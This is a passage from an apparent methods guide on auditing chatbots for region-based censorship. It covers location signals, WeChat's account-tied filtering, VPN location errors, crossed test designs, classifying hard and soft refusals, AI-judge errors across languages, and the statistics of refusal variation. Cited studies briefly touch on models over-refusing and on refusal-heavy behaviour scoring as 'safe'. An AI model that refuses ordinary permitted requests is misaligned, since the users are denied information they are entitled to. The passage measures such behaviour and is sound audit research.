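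A rule can also require several signals at once. On devices bought outside mainland China, Apple switches off Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, only while the user is in mainland China and their Apple account is also set to mainland China. On devices bought in mainland China, the features do not work at all, so the place of purchase is another location signal. Constantin (2026) reports in *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen* that Apple plans to launch the features in China in December 2026, with Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, inside its assistant Siri. These rules restrict features, but a provider could restrict answers in the same way.

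For some rules, changing the network connection makes no difference. When Apple opened iPhones to rival app stores in the EU, it required users to have an EU account and to be physically in the EU. AppleInsider reported that the phone checked its own location and sent Apple only the user's eligibility, so a VPN could not get around the check.

The last two signals in the table reach the model directly. Someone who writes "I live in Ankara" tells the model where they are, whatever their IP address or account. The model may then become more cautious without any rule from the provider. Models also answer differently in different languages for reasons unrelated to filtering. Testers should leave their location out of their questions unless they are testing the effect of stating it.

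### A filter that followed the phone number

The best-documented case of a filter tied to an account comes from WeChat, a messaging app owned by the Chinese company Tencent. Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016) found that WeChat censored keywords only for people who had registered with a mainland Chinese phone number. The filter stayed on even if they later linked the account to a foreign number or left China to study, travel or live abroad.

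The researchers had first investigated the filter in 2013, after users outside China complained that messages about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, were not getting through. Tencent blamed a technical error. In May 2013, an account with an American number could not send the Chinese name of Falun Gong from a Chinese network but could from an American one, so the filter seemed to depend on the network. That December, an account with a Chinese number could not send the name from a Canadian network, which suggested that the filter depended on the account. In early 2014 the researchers tried again, including with a VPN based in China and false GPS positions, and found no censorship. The VPN and false GPS positions may have failed to reproduce the conditions that triggered the filter, or Tencent may have changed it.

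The main tests in 2016 used two accounts registered with Chinese phone numbers, one with a Canadian number and one with an American number. They covered 26,821 keywords that other Chinese apps had censored. When the Chinese accounts sent these in group chats, 174 triggered WeChat's filter. Of these, 79 were combinations of terms that did not trigger it individually. For example, a message containing the Chinese for "six four" (a reference to the Tiananmen massacre of 4 June 1989), "student" and "democracy movement" disappeared, although WeChat delivered each term separately.

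WeChat used to warn senders that local laws prevented a message from being delivered. By 2016 it had stopped, so people could discover the censorship only by comparing the messages sent with those received.

Citizen Lab also tested WeChat's built-in browser with a list of the million most popular websites, using three combinations of account and network:

- a Canadian account on an American network
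- a Chinese account on an American network
- a Chinese account on a Chinese network

Some results changed from one attempt to the next, possibly because requests reached servers with different versions of the list. The researchers retested every site on which the three combinations disagreed and dropped it if the combinations then agreed, because they would rather miss a real difference than report a false one.

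WeChat blocked 41 sites for the Chinese account on both networks but not for the Canadian account. About three quarters were gambling sites, and a fifth were news and media. A test that used the Canadian account and changed only the IP address could not have found this blocking. The network also had some effect, since another 24 sites opened without WeChat's usual warning page for both accounts on the American network, but not for the Chinese account on the Chinese network.

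The results don't include the fourth combination, a Canadian account on a Chinese network. They show that a Chinese account was enough to trigger the 41 blocks, but not whether a Chinese network alone would have been enough, as it apparently was for one keyword in May 2013.

Citizen Lab could not determine why the filter stayed with the account. It may have been an oversight, or Tencent may have wanted to keep censoring Chinese users wherever they went. Tencent may also have tied all its China-only features, including the filter, to the registration number so that travellers would not lose services such as mobile payments. Chatbot providers could unintentionally create a similar rule if they use one country setting for billing, features and content.

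Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) reported that accounts first registered to mainland Chinese phone numbers were still under WeChat's Chinese terms after users changed numbers. Open Technology Fund's *ICFP WeChat Privacy Report Part 1* (2023) also described the censorship as applying to users with mainland accounts. The messaging app LINE also filtered people who registered with Chinese numbers, but according to Citizen Lab, the filter did not persist after they changed numbers. Twitter instead withheld posts based on the user's current location.

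### What a VPN changes

A VPN changes the IP address but not the other location signals, and the new address may not be in the country the VPN company advertises. Zachary Weinberg, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, once tried to open a gambling site from Pittsburgh through a VPN server advertised as being in Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia shows visitors to such sites a notice that gambling is prohibited, but none appeared. The server was in Germany, according to the university.

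Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, checked 2,269 servers from seven VPN companies that together claimed to cover 222 countries and territories. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel at most about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a message takes 10 milliseconds to reach a server and return, the server cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Each measurement from a computer in a known place therefore limits the server to a circle on the map, and the server must be where the circles overlap. Most VPN servers did not respond to direct timing requests, so the team sent messages through them and subtracted the travel time between its own computer and the VPN server.

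At least a third of the VPN servers were not in the advertised country. The team could confidently confirm about half of the locations, all in countries where renting a server is easy. Claims to have servers in countries where renting one is difficult were almost always false, and these are often the countries that censorship researchers most want to study. HackerNoon reports that IPinfo, which sells location data, later checked 20 large VPN companies and also found that most misrepresent where their servers are.

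A VPN server that isn't in its advertised country is useless for studying network censorship in that country, but it may still work for studying a chatbot. Services commonly look up a user's country in a database of IP addresses, and Weinberg and colleagues found that five popular databases agreed with the VPN companies' claims more often than the timing measurements did. The researchers suspected that the companies had influenced the databases, but had no hard evidence. If a chatbot provider relied on one of these databases, it could treat a German server advertised as Saudi as if it were in Saudi Arabia, and apply its Saudi rules.

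However, the tester does not know which database the provider uses or how current it is. Google's *Report IP problems* warns that correcting an address may take more than a month. The tester can check which area Gemini assumes by asking it "What's the weather?" in a separate conversation, since Google gives this as an example of a question that requires the user's location. A filter elsewhere in the service could still use a different signal.

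Services can also recognise VPN addresses. IPGeolocation sells VPN detection, and its *What Is VPN Detection and How Does It Work?* says the company subscribes to VPN services, connects to every region they offer and records the addresses. It also says that ordinary consumers almost never connect from data centres, where VPN companies keep many of their servers. A chatbot provider that recognised a VPN could refuse the connection or ask the user to prove they are human. It could also ignore the address and use the location associated with the user's account. In that case the tester would see no difference between countries and might wrongly conclude there was no regional filter.

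Switching countries can also trigger login security checks. OpenAI uses location to detect unusual login activity, and Google lists signing in from a new city as an example of such activity. An account that appears in Ankara, Riyadh and Hanoi within an hour looks stolen. Testers should keep each account on one connection as far as the experiment allows. They should record a rejected login as a missing result, because the chatbot never received the question. Counting it as a refusal would make the countries with the least reliable VPN servers appear to have the most filtering.

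### The API and the consumer app

Testing through a developer API avoids many of these problems. A program can send thousands of identical requests, often to a named version of the model, with no memory of earlier conversations. The Oversight Board used cloud APIs to control these conditions when it compared ten models.

An API request also lacks much of the location information that a regional filter might use. It has an IP address and an account with billing details, but normally no app store region, interface language or phone position. When another company builds its own chatbot on the API, the model's provider usually receives the request from that company's server, so the IP address shows the server's location, not the user's. The provider's statements about its app may also not apply to the API. OpenAI's privacy policy, for example, excludes content that OpenAI processes for API customers,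 which falls under separate agreements.

A filter in the app may be absent from the API, as the block on David Mayer's name was. Finding no filtering in the API is therefore weak evidence that the app has none. A regional difference that appears in both suggests that the cause is something they share, such as the model or a common filter. If the difference appears only in the app, the cause is more likely to be the app's system prompt, its own filters or its search results. However, the app may also be running a different version of the model, which makes the comparison less reliable.

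Researchers looking for undisclosed filtering that affects the public have to study mainly the app, because most people use it and OpenAI's promise to mark legal omissions covers only products it offers directly to consumers. The API is more useful as a second measurement after a difference has appeared in the app.

### Crossing the signals

Suppose a chatbot writes a flyer criticising President Erdogan for users in Australia, and testers want to know whether it refuses users in Turkey. If they compare the responses given to a volunteer in Ankara and a colleague in Sydney, several signals differ at once, so a refusal in Ankara would not show which one mattered.

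In a crossed design, testers try every combination of IP country, account country and language. Two options for each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. If testers send 20 requests for each combination, every one in a new conversation, they send 160 in total. In the table, "R" marks the combinations in which a filter would cause refusals, assuming it always worked and the chatbot never refused for any other reason.

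| IP address | Account | Language | IP rule | Account rule | Language rule | Both IP and account required | Either IP or account enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Turkey | Turkish | R | R | R | R | R |
| Turkey | Turkey | English | R | R | – | R | R |
| Turkey | Australia | Turkish | R | – | R | – | R |
| Turkey | Australia | English | R | – | – | – | R |
| Australia | Turkey | Turkish | – | R | R | – | R |
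| Australia | Turkey | English | – | R | – | – | R |
| Australia | Australia | Turkish | – | – | R | – | – |
| Australia | Australia | English | – | – | – | – | – |

Real results would be less tidy. Imagine that the eight combinations, from top to bottom, produced 19, 18, 3, 1, 18, 17, 2 and 2 refusals out of 20. The Turkish accounts received 72 refusals in 80 requests (90%) and the Australian accounts 8 in 80 (10%). The same results split almost evenly by IP address (41 refusals for Turkey and 39 for Australia) and by language (42 for Turkish and 38 for English). The refusals in this example depended on the account, as filtering did on WeChat.

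A test that used an Australian account and English, and changed only the IP address, would have compared the fourth combination with the eighth. It would have found one refusal in Turkey and two in Australia, and missed the filter.

Testers have to look at the individual combinations as well as the averages. Under a rule like Apple's, which requires both signals, only the first two combinations produce refusals. The averages would show 50% refusals for Turkish IP addresses and none for Australian ones, with the same split for accounts. That could suggest two separate rules, even though neither signal has any effect on its own.

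Changing one signal at a time can mislead too. If either a Turkish IP address or a Turkish account is enough to trigger the filter, a tester who starts with both will still get refusals after changing either one alone. The tester might conclude that neither signal matters, when the refusals would stop only if both changed.

The language comparison is the hardest to interpret, because translating a request also changes its wording. Testers should first compare results across IP addresses and accounts within each language. If a chatbot refuses a request whenever it is written in Turkish, even from an Australian account in Australia, the refusal also affects Turkish speakers outside Turkey and does not by itself show a regional filter. Testers also need several accounts for each country, since any one account might be part of a company experiment or unusual in some other way.

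"Account country" in this design still combines several signals. If the refusals vary with the account country, a second round can separate the phone number from the billing address and the store region, as far as the provider allows them to differ. Testing all 256 combinations of the eight signals from the start would take 5,120 requests per question, at 20 requests per combination. It takes fewer requests to first compare accounts and connections that are Turkish in every respect with ones that are Australian in every respect, then separate the signals only for questions where the answers differ.

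## What counts as a blocked answer

A filtered chatbot may return several paragraphs of fluent text, with no block page or other sign that anything is missing. Before testers can compare refusal rates between countries, they have to decide which answers count as refusals, and that decision alone can more than triple the rate.

### Six outcomes for one question

In an invented example, a dam at Arden collapsed in 2019, killing 212 people, and an official inquiry found that the water ministry had ignored two warnings from engineers. A user asks a chatbot what happened at Arden and who was to blame. The table shows what a filter could do to the answer, from most to least visible.

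| Outcome | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Error | "Something went wrong." |
| Refusal message | "I can't discuss this event." |
| Removed answer | Two sentences about the collapse appear, then vanish, and "Let's talk about something else" replaces them. |
| Evasion | "Dams are complex structures, and many factors affect their safety." |
| Omission | "The dam collapsed in 2019, killing 212 people. Rescuers worked for nine days." |
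| Changed content | "Record rainfall destroyed the dam. The inquiry praised the ministry's response." |

Errors, refusal messages and removed answers are hard refusals, because the user can tell that the chatbot has not answered. Evasion, omission and changed content are soft refusals. A user who knew nothing about Arden might notice the evasion, but would have no reason to doubt an answer that left out the inquiry or misreported it.

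Even visible outcomes can mislead testers. An error may come from an overloaded server rather than a filter. If a chatbot starts to answer and then replaces the text with a refusal, testers who save only the final text will record the refusal and miss the partial answer.

Many answers fall between these outcomes, and researchers classify them differently. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of whom models refuse to write about, an answer that does everything the user asked but adds a disclaimer can count as a "partial refusal". *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) instead grades how much of the request a response fulfils (none, an alternative, part or all), so an answer with a warning can still count as full. The second approach suits a search for filters better, because a user who gets the whole story of Arden with a caution about sensitive topics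 hasn't lost any information.

### Recognising hard refusals

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) collected descriptions of 2,371 political figures from 14 models made by American, Chinese, Russian, French and Israeli companies. Each prompt was "Tell me about" followed by a name, in whichever of the six official United Nations languages the model supported.

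The researchers divided hard refusals into errors, canned refusals and generated refusals. They counted a refusal as canned if identical text appeared in response to many different names. Generated refusals vary in wording, so to find them the researchers gave another language model each response and a summary of the person's Wikipedia page. This model classified the response as matching the summary, describing someone else or refusing. Of 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals and 8.8% were unreliable descriptions. The researchers excluded the unreliable descriptions because a company is unlikely to make its model invent things on purpose.

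Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT gave canned refusals, as Baidu's Wenxiaoyan occasionally did, and all the models gave generated refusals. Noels and colleagues assume that errors and canned refusals come from filters outside the model, and that generated refusals come from its training. Canned refusals are the closest equivalent to the block pages in OONI's database, because once testers have identified the wording, software can find every copy. But a model can also learn a stock phrase in training, so repeated wording does not prove that an outside filter produced it.

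Some of the responses counted as refusals were probably not caused by filtering. In one, Gemini responded that there were two prominent men called Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut. In another, Mistral's model did not recognise a misspelt name.

Judges labelling AI responses tend to agree about hard refusals. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three AI judges labelled responses to criminal court rulings. Their agreement was about 0.98 for refusals but only 0.75 to 0.80 for disclaimers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

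### Finding what an answer leaves out

To detect an omission, researchers need to know what a complete answer would contain. Noels and colleagues judged this by comparing each model's answer with those of the other models. They used a language model to check whether each description credited the person with advancing, or accused them of harming, each item on three lists: the UN's development goals, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and international crimes such as genocide. If at least 80% of the models mentioned an accusation or achievement, the researchers classified its omission by another model as "soft censorship".

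For example, the models' answers agreed on at least one criminal accusation against each of 310 figures born in a group of developed countries. GPT-4o's English answers left out such an accusation for 9% of them. Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT tended to omit more than the others, but they also wrote shorter answers, and the researchers did not adjust for length.

The method also depends on agreement between models, which was rare for figures from some countries. The models' answers agreed on an accusation for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, compared with 102 of the 408 born elsewhere in Asia. Because most of the models were Western, a Chinese or Russian model could appear to omit something when its answer simply reflected a different view of the person.

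A regional test can avoid much of this problem by using the same chatbot's answers from other countries as the baseline. If the chatbot mentions the Arden inquiry in nearly every answer outside the country and almost never inside it, testers do not need other companies' models to establish that the inquiry belongs in the answer.

### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can include information that the answer omits. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used this reasoning to audit DeepSeek-R1 in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles censored in China, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each as a social issue. They also asked about 20 topics unrelated to Chinese politics, such as the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics.

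Twelve of the sensitive topics (1.9%) drew a hard refusal. Four returned the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight returned nothing. The researchers then counted how many of the topic's keywords in the reasoning also appeared in the answer. For 72 topics (about 11%), the reasoning contained keywords but the answer contained none of them. Most of these answers would probably count as evasions on the scale above. None of the 20 comparison topics produced such an answer, but this is weak evidence because a group that small would still produce none about one time in ten if its true rate were also 11%. Comparing the full range of keyword scores gave more convincing evidence, with statistically significant differences for both specific events and general issues.

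Qiu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the answer that R1 should have given. They fed its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, and looked for words in the response that were missing from R1's actual answer. For the 360 general issues, "government" was missing from 66 answers and "leader" from 65. For the 286 specific events, "transparency" was missing from 52.

This is suggestive but hard to interpret. In both groups, the most common missing word meant "review" or "comment", followed by "dimension". V3 may have been reviewing the reasoning as if it were an essay. If so, some of the missing words reflect that different task. V3 also comes from the same company as R1 and could leave out the same things, which would hide an omission.

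In a regional test, a chatbot's reasoning is most useful as a second record to compare with its answer. If the reasoning mentions the Arden inquiry in every country but the answer omits it in only one, the model evidently had the information in that country too. The comparison does not show whether training or a separate filter caused the omission, and many providers show users only a summary of the reasoning or none at all.

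### Three classifiers, one set of answers

*There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to count soft refusals, covering more than 700,000 responses from 15 models in 13 languages. The researchers also tested whether answers vary with the country a request comes from, but their results depend on how they labelled the responses.

Their examples include answers with changed content. When they asked Alibaba's Qwen 3 about the persecution of Uyghur Muslims, it replied that the Chinese government had always respected religious freedom and that there had never been "re-education camps" in Xinjiang. They ran the model on their own servers, so a regional filter at Alibaba could not have caused the reply, and anyone who downloads the model could get a similar one.

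Three general-purpose models labelled every response for hard refusals, and the researchers used the majority label. The models' individual hard-refusal rates were close, ranging from 7.11% to 9.77%. For soft refusals, the researchers used Gemini, ChatGPT and a custom classifier, a smaller model they trained only for this task. Gemini labelled 15.72% of the same responses as soft refusals, ChatGPT labelled 16.68%, and the custom classifier labelled 53.92%.

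The order was reversed for WizardLM, an older model without safety training that the team included as an uncensored baseline. The custom classifier flagged 13.16% of its responses, Gemini 19.78% and ChatGPT 42.08%. According to Lipphardt and colleagues, WizardLM often endorses hateful statements, and Gemini and ChatGPT wrongly label this as soft moderation. If so, some of their flags marked objectionable answers rather than withheld ones.

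The custom classifier has a different problem. For example, unlike the general models, it flagged Gemini's reply to the statement "Gay people are a burden to our society," in which Gemini strongly disagreed and gave its reasons. Lipphardt and colleagues argue that this reply is a form of soft moderation because the user wanted support for a hateful view, not a debate, and Gemini declined to give that support.

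That reply is not filtering in any useful sense, because the instruction sent with each statement asked the model only to respond to it, and Gemini did so openly and at length. A definition based on what the user hoped to hear would count every honest correction as a refusal. The case would be different if the user had asked for an essay defending the statement and received one attacking it. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* classes the opposite viewpoint as an alternative to what the user requested, and that description would fit such an essay.

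Disagreement can still matter when it varies by country. If a chatbot agrees that a president should resign when asked from any country except the president's own, testers should report this as a change of position but leave it out of the refusal rate.

The researchers' classifier labelled 98.7% of its test examples correctly, and two people who checked more than 12,000 of its classifications found 91% of them accurate. But the test examples came from the same collection as the training data. That collection was mostly ChatGPT's responses to 102 provocative prompts and 102 harmless ones, such as "Today's weather is sunny." A classifier could score well on these by recognising a sensitive topic, whether or not the response was evasive. The human check is stronger evidence that the classifier follows the team's definition, but that definition includes disagreement, and people who share it will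 confirm labels based on disagreement.

The classifier's public Hugging Face page, *Classifier_30k*, does not list the languages the classifier can handle, which is a serious gap for a comparison between countries.

### Labelling errors that differ by language

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by government AI institutes from several countries, compared an AI judge's labels with those of human annotators in ten languages. The labels differed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but in no more than 5% in four of the other languages. Disagreements most often arose when a response began with a warning and then gave harmful details, which the judge accepted but the humans did not. The figures therefore mainly reflect judgements about safety, and the judge could make fewer or more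 errors in spotting refusals.

The study also found that models phrase refusals differently in different languages. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, they tended to avoid direct rejection, which would seem impolite. In Cantonese, they sometimes offered a harmless alternative without declining, or told the user "You should not do that." A judge that looks for "I can't help with that" would miss refusals more often in these languages than in English.

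Labeling errors can also inflate the refusal rate. For *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) had a native speaker check 320 of an AI judge's labels in each of five Indian languages. In four of the languages, the speaker accepted more than 92% of the labels. In Telugu, the speaker rejected 68 labels, all for responses that the judge had marked as refusals but the speaker thought complied. If the speaker was right, the judge overstated the refusal rate in that sample by 21 percentage points.

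A second AI judge agreed with the first on 93.9% of a larger set of Telugu responses, so comparing the two judges would not have revealed the problem. The human check was also imperfect, because each language had only one reviewer, the reviewers could see the judge's label, and four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disputes. The Telugu reviewer may have had a stricter idea of what a refusal is.

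Many studies would not show whether an LLM judge is more reliable in some languages than in others. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes several that report their judge's reliability only as an average across languages.

### How the errors distort a comparison

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals, and specificity is the share of real answers that it labels as answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula that connects them to the rate a study reports:

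apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose testers send 1,000 requests in English from Australia and the same 1,000 in Turkish from Turkey. The chatbot has no regional filter and refuses 100 requests in each country. The judge catches 95% of refusals in both languages, but it wrongly labels 2% of the other responses as refusals in English and 20% in Turkish.

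| | English, from Australia | Turkish, from Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Real refusals labelled as refusals | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Real answers labelled as refusals | 18 of 900 | 180 of 900 |
| Apparent refusal rate | 11.3% | 27.5% |

The testers would report a 16-point gap that does not exist. Sending more requests would only make the false gap look more certain, because the judge would make the same mistakes on the new answers.

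If the judge has the same error rates in both countries, the measured difference in refusals will be smaller than the real one. For example, if the true refusal rates are 10% in Australia and 40% in Turkey, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both, the measured rates will be 17% and 38%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 21. In general, equal error rates multiply the true gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here. With a weak judge, a moderate regional filter could therefore look like ordinary variation.

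*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both numbers from a sample that people have labelled, then reversing the formula:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the Turkish answers this gives 0.075 ÷ 0.75, or 10%, which is correct, but the result depends heavily on the labelled sample. If the human labels had put the judge's specificity at 85% instead of 80%, the corrected rate would have been nearly 16%, and at 75% it would have been under 4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator approaches zero. Testers also need a separate labelled sample for each language, because reusing one assumes that the judge makes the same errors in all of them.

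### Labels that testers can check

Where possible, it is simpler to avoid the problem by comparing countries within each language, as in the crossed design. Labelling errors that differ by language then cannot create a false gap between countries.

People should label at least a sample of the answers without knowing which country each came from or what the AI judge decided. Vij and colleagues recommend blind testing and cross-checking by several annotators. Shuffling the answers from all vantage points together prevents an annotator who expects censorship in Turkey from reading it into an ambiguous Turkish result. If two people label each answer independently, their disagreements show which parts of the definition are unclear.

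The choice of question matters most. Before collecting answers to the question about Arden, testers can list the facts a complete answer would include: the year, the death toll, the inquiry, and the ministry's failure to act on two warnings. An annotator then records whether each answer states, omits or contradicts each fact. This method doesn't work for "What do you think of the government's record on dam safety?", which has no complete answer, so nobody can say what a vague response left out.

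Suppose 20 answers from inside the country and 20 from outside all give the year and the death toll. The count of refusals is zero in both places. But 18 of the outside answers mention the ignored warnings, compared with one of the inside answers. Checking the answers against the fact list reveals this difference and identifies the omitted fact. It also distinguishes omitted content from changed content, since an answer that gives rain as the cause contradicts the inquiry's finding rather than leaving it out.

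A chatbot can leave out facts to keep an answer short, so testers should follow up in the same conversation by asking about the missing facts, such as what an inquiry concluded. A chatbot that was only being brief will supply them. One that is filtering them has to refuse, evade or give a false answer, all of which are easier to recognise than the original omission.

Checking answers against a list of facts can miss slant. An answer can include all four facts about Arden and still spend most of its length praising the ministry. To detect this, testers would have to measure emphasis and tone, and annotators are likely to disagree about those more often.

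## Telling a regional difference from chance

Chatbot testers need to measure a refusal rate for each question and place, whereas a website test can simply find that a site is blocked or not. The refusal rate p is the share of repeated, identical requests that the chatbot refuses. A regional filter raises p in one country, but the number of refusals also varies by chance when p is the same everywhere. Testers therefore have to work out how large a difference chance alone could produce.

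### One request per place

Take a question that a chatbot refuses 20% of the time, wherever the user is. A tester asks it once in Turkey and once from the control in Australia. The chance of a refusal in Turkey is p and the chance of an answer in Australia is 1 − p, so the chance of getting both is

p(1 − p) = 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%

Even with no filter, a tester who asked 1,000 such questions would find about 160 that the chatbot refused in Turkey and answered in Australia, and about 160 others that it answered in Turkey and refused in Australia. A tester who looks only for refusals in Turkey would miss the second group, which is the clearest sign that the differences are due to chance.

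Lipphardt and colleagues list the lack of repeated queries as a limitation of their twelve-country study. They write that they would ideally have asked each question several times, for example five, and taken the majority result. At a refusal rate of 20%, at least three of five answers are refusals only 5.8% of the time, so taking the majority would cut the false anomalies from 160 to about 55 per 1,000 questions. Recording the number of refusals is better still, because a majority vote treats three refusals out of five the same as five out of five.

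The figure of 160 assumes that every question has a refusal rate of 20%. If the chatbot always refused 200 of the questions and always answered the other 800, its average refusal rate would also be 20%, but asking each question once from each place would produce no false anomalies. The number of false anomalies therefore depends on how many questions get a different response from one attempt to the next.

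### How often refusals flip

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often four small open models responded differently to the same harmful request. Each model received 876 requests, five times at each of four temperatures. Temperature is the setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. An AI judge labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance, and Larsen counted a request as flipping if its five labels were not all the same.

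| Model | Requests that flipped, temperature 0 | Requests that flipped, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

For Llama, a single response matched the majority of the five 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at 1.0. The results at 1.0 imply that two responses to the same request received different labels about 12% of the time. If every request had the model's average refusal rate of 79%, this would have happened 33% of the time. The figure was much lower because most of the requests were so plainly harmful that the model nearly always refused them.

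The flips were concentrated in borderline requests. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses, across all temperatures, had the same label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. Larsen did not test political requests, but they may be more like the copyright requests, since models have no obvious rule for them.

Some of the flips came from how the responses were labeled. Counting partial answers as refusals reduced the average share of requests that flipped at least once in the 20 responses from 24.9% to 11.4%. The judge also sometimes gave identical text different labels, which explains at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero.

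Larger commercial models also differ in stability. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports an experiment in which three models answered two survey questions as imaginary respondents, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.2. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 and 0.77. The experiment measured opinions rather than refusals, but the results suggest that testers have to measure the variation separately for each chatbot.

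### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, a chatbot's answer can change because rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order can still affect the last few.

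*The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes much of the variation to the batches in which servers process users' requests. The size of a batch can determine the order in which numbers are added, and therefore how the results are rounded. The same batch can give the same result every time, but a user can't control who else is asking questions at that moment.

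*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such rounding errors have a negligible effect on words with a probability near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on words with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. If a model is about equally likely to start its answer with "Sorry" or "Here", rounding can determine whether it refuses.

Most changes in a response's wording don't affect whether the model refuses. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that in repeated runs at temperature zero, 12% to 58% of responses were identical, depending on the model, but the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

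According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the number and type of processors can also change the output. A provider that serves Turkey and Australia from data centres with different hardware could therefore create a small but lasting difference in refusal rates, and sending more requests would only confirm it. Consumer apps normally have no temperature setting, so testers have to accept the variation and measure it.

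### How many requests a test needs

Testers usually call a difference significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when both places have the same refusal rate. The probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size is its power, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For refusal rates p₁ and p₂, the number of requests needed in each place is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

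The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 20% to 30%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 requests per place.

| Refusal rate at the control | Refusal rate in the country tested | Requests per place |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 14% | 34% | 68 |
| 20% | 60% | 20 |

The rates in the third row are the Oversight Board's averages for flyers and limericks about permissive and restrictive jurisdictions. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of requests needed. The formula also slightly underestimates that number, especially for small samples.

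A rise in the refusal rate from 20% to 30% could come from a filter that acts only some of the time. If the rate without the filter is p, and the filter stops a share f of the answers that would otherwise get through, the rate becomes p + f(1 − p). When p is 20%, stopping one in eight of those answers raises the rate to 30%. Such a filter would be a nuisance to users, who could ask again, but testers would need a very large number of queries to find it.

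A filter that refuses every request from one country and none from the other takes far fewer requests to detect. Suppose the chatbot refuses all four requests from Turkey and answers all four from Australia. If location made no difference, the four refusals would be equally likely to fall on any four of the eight requests, which can be chosen in 70 ways. Only two of those put all the refusals in one country, so the probability of a split this extreme is 2 ÷ 70, or 0.029, which is below 5%. This calculation is called Fisher's exact test, and its result is a p-value. Three requests per country would not be enough, because the probability would then be 2 ÷ 20, or 0.10.

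Four requests are enough only if the control answers every time. If a question is normally refused 20% of the time, the chance of four answers in a row is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the test would usually miss even a filter that blocks every request. Two models wrote the flyer against President Erdogan on all five of the Board's attempts from Australia. If either model refused five out of five requests from Turkey, the p-value would be 2 ÷ 252, or 0.008.

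All of these calculations assume that requests are independent and that each has the same probability of a given outcome. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, uses this model to estimate how often safety failures occur, but warns that repeated responses may be correlated, for example because of temporary server conditions. Correlation would make the estimates look more precise than they are.

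Correlation between requests from the same account can greatly reduce the information they provide. If testers send 20 requests from each of 15 accounts, and requests from the same account have a correlation of 0.05, the standard correction divides the total of 300 by 1 + 19 × 0.05. The 300 requests therefore contain about as much information as 154 independent ones. Testers gain more from adding accounts and spreading requests over several days than from sending another hundred through the same account in an afternoon.

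### Thousands of comparisons

A study of 12 countries has 66 pairs to compare. With 1,000 questions, that makes 66,000 comparisons, and a 5% error rate would allow up to 3,300 false discoveries.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Each comparison's threshold becomes 0.05 ÷ 66,000, or 0.00000076. This keeps the chance of one or more false discoveries in the whole study below 5%.

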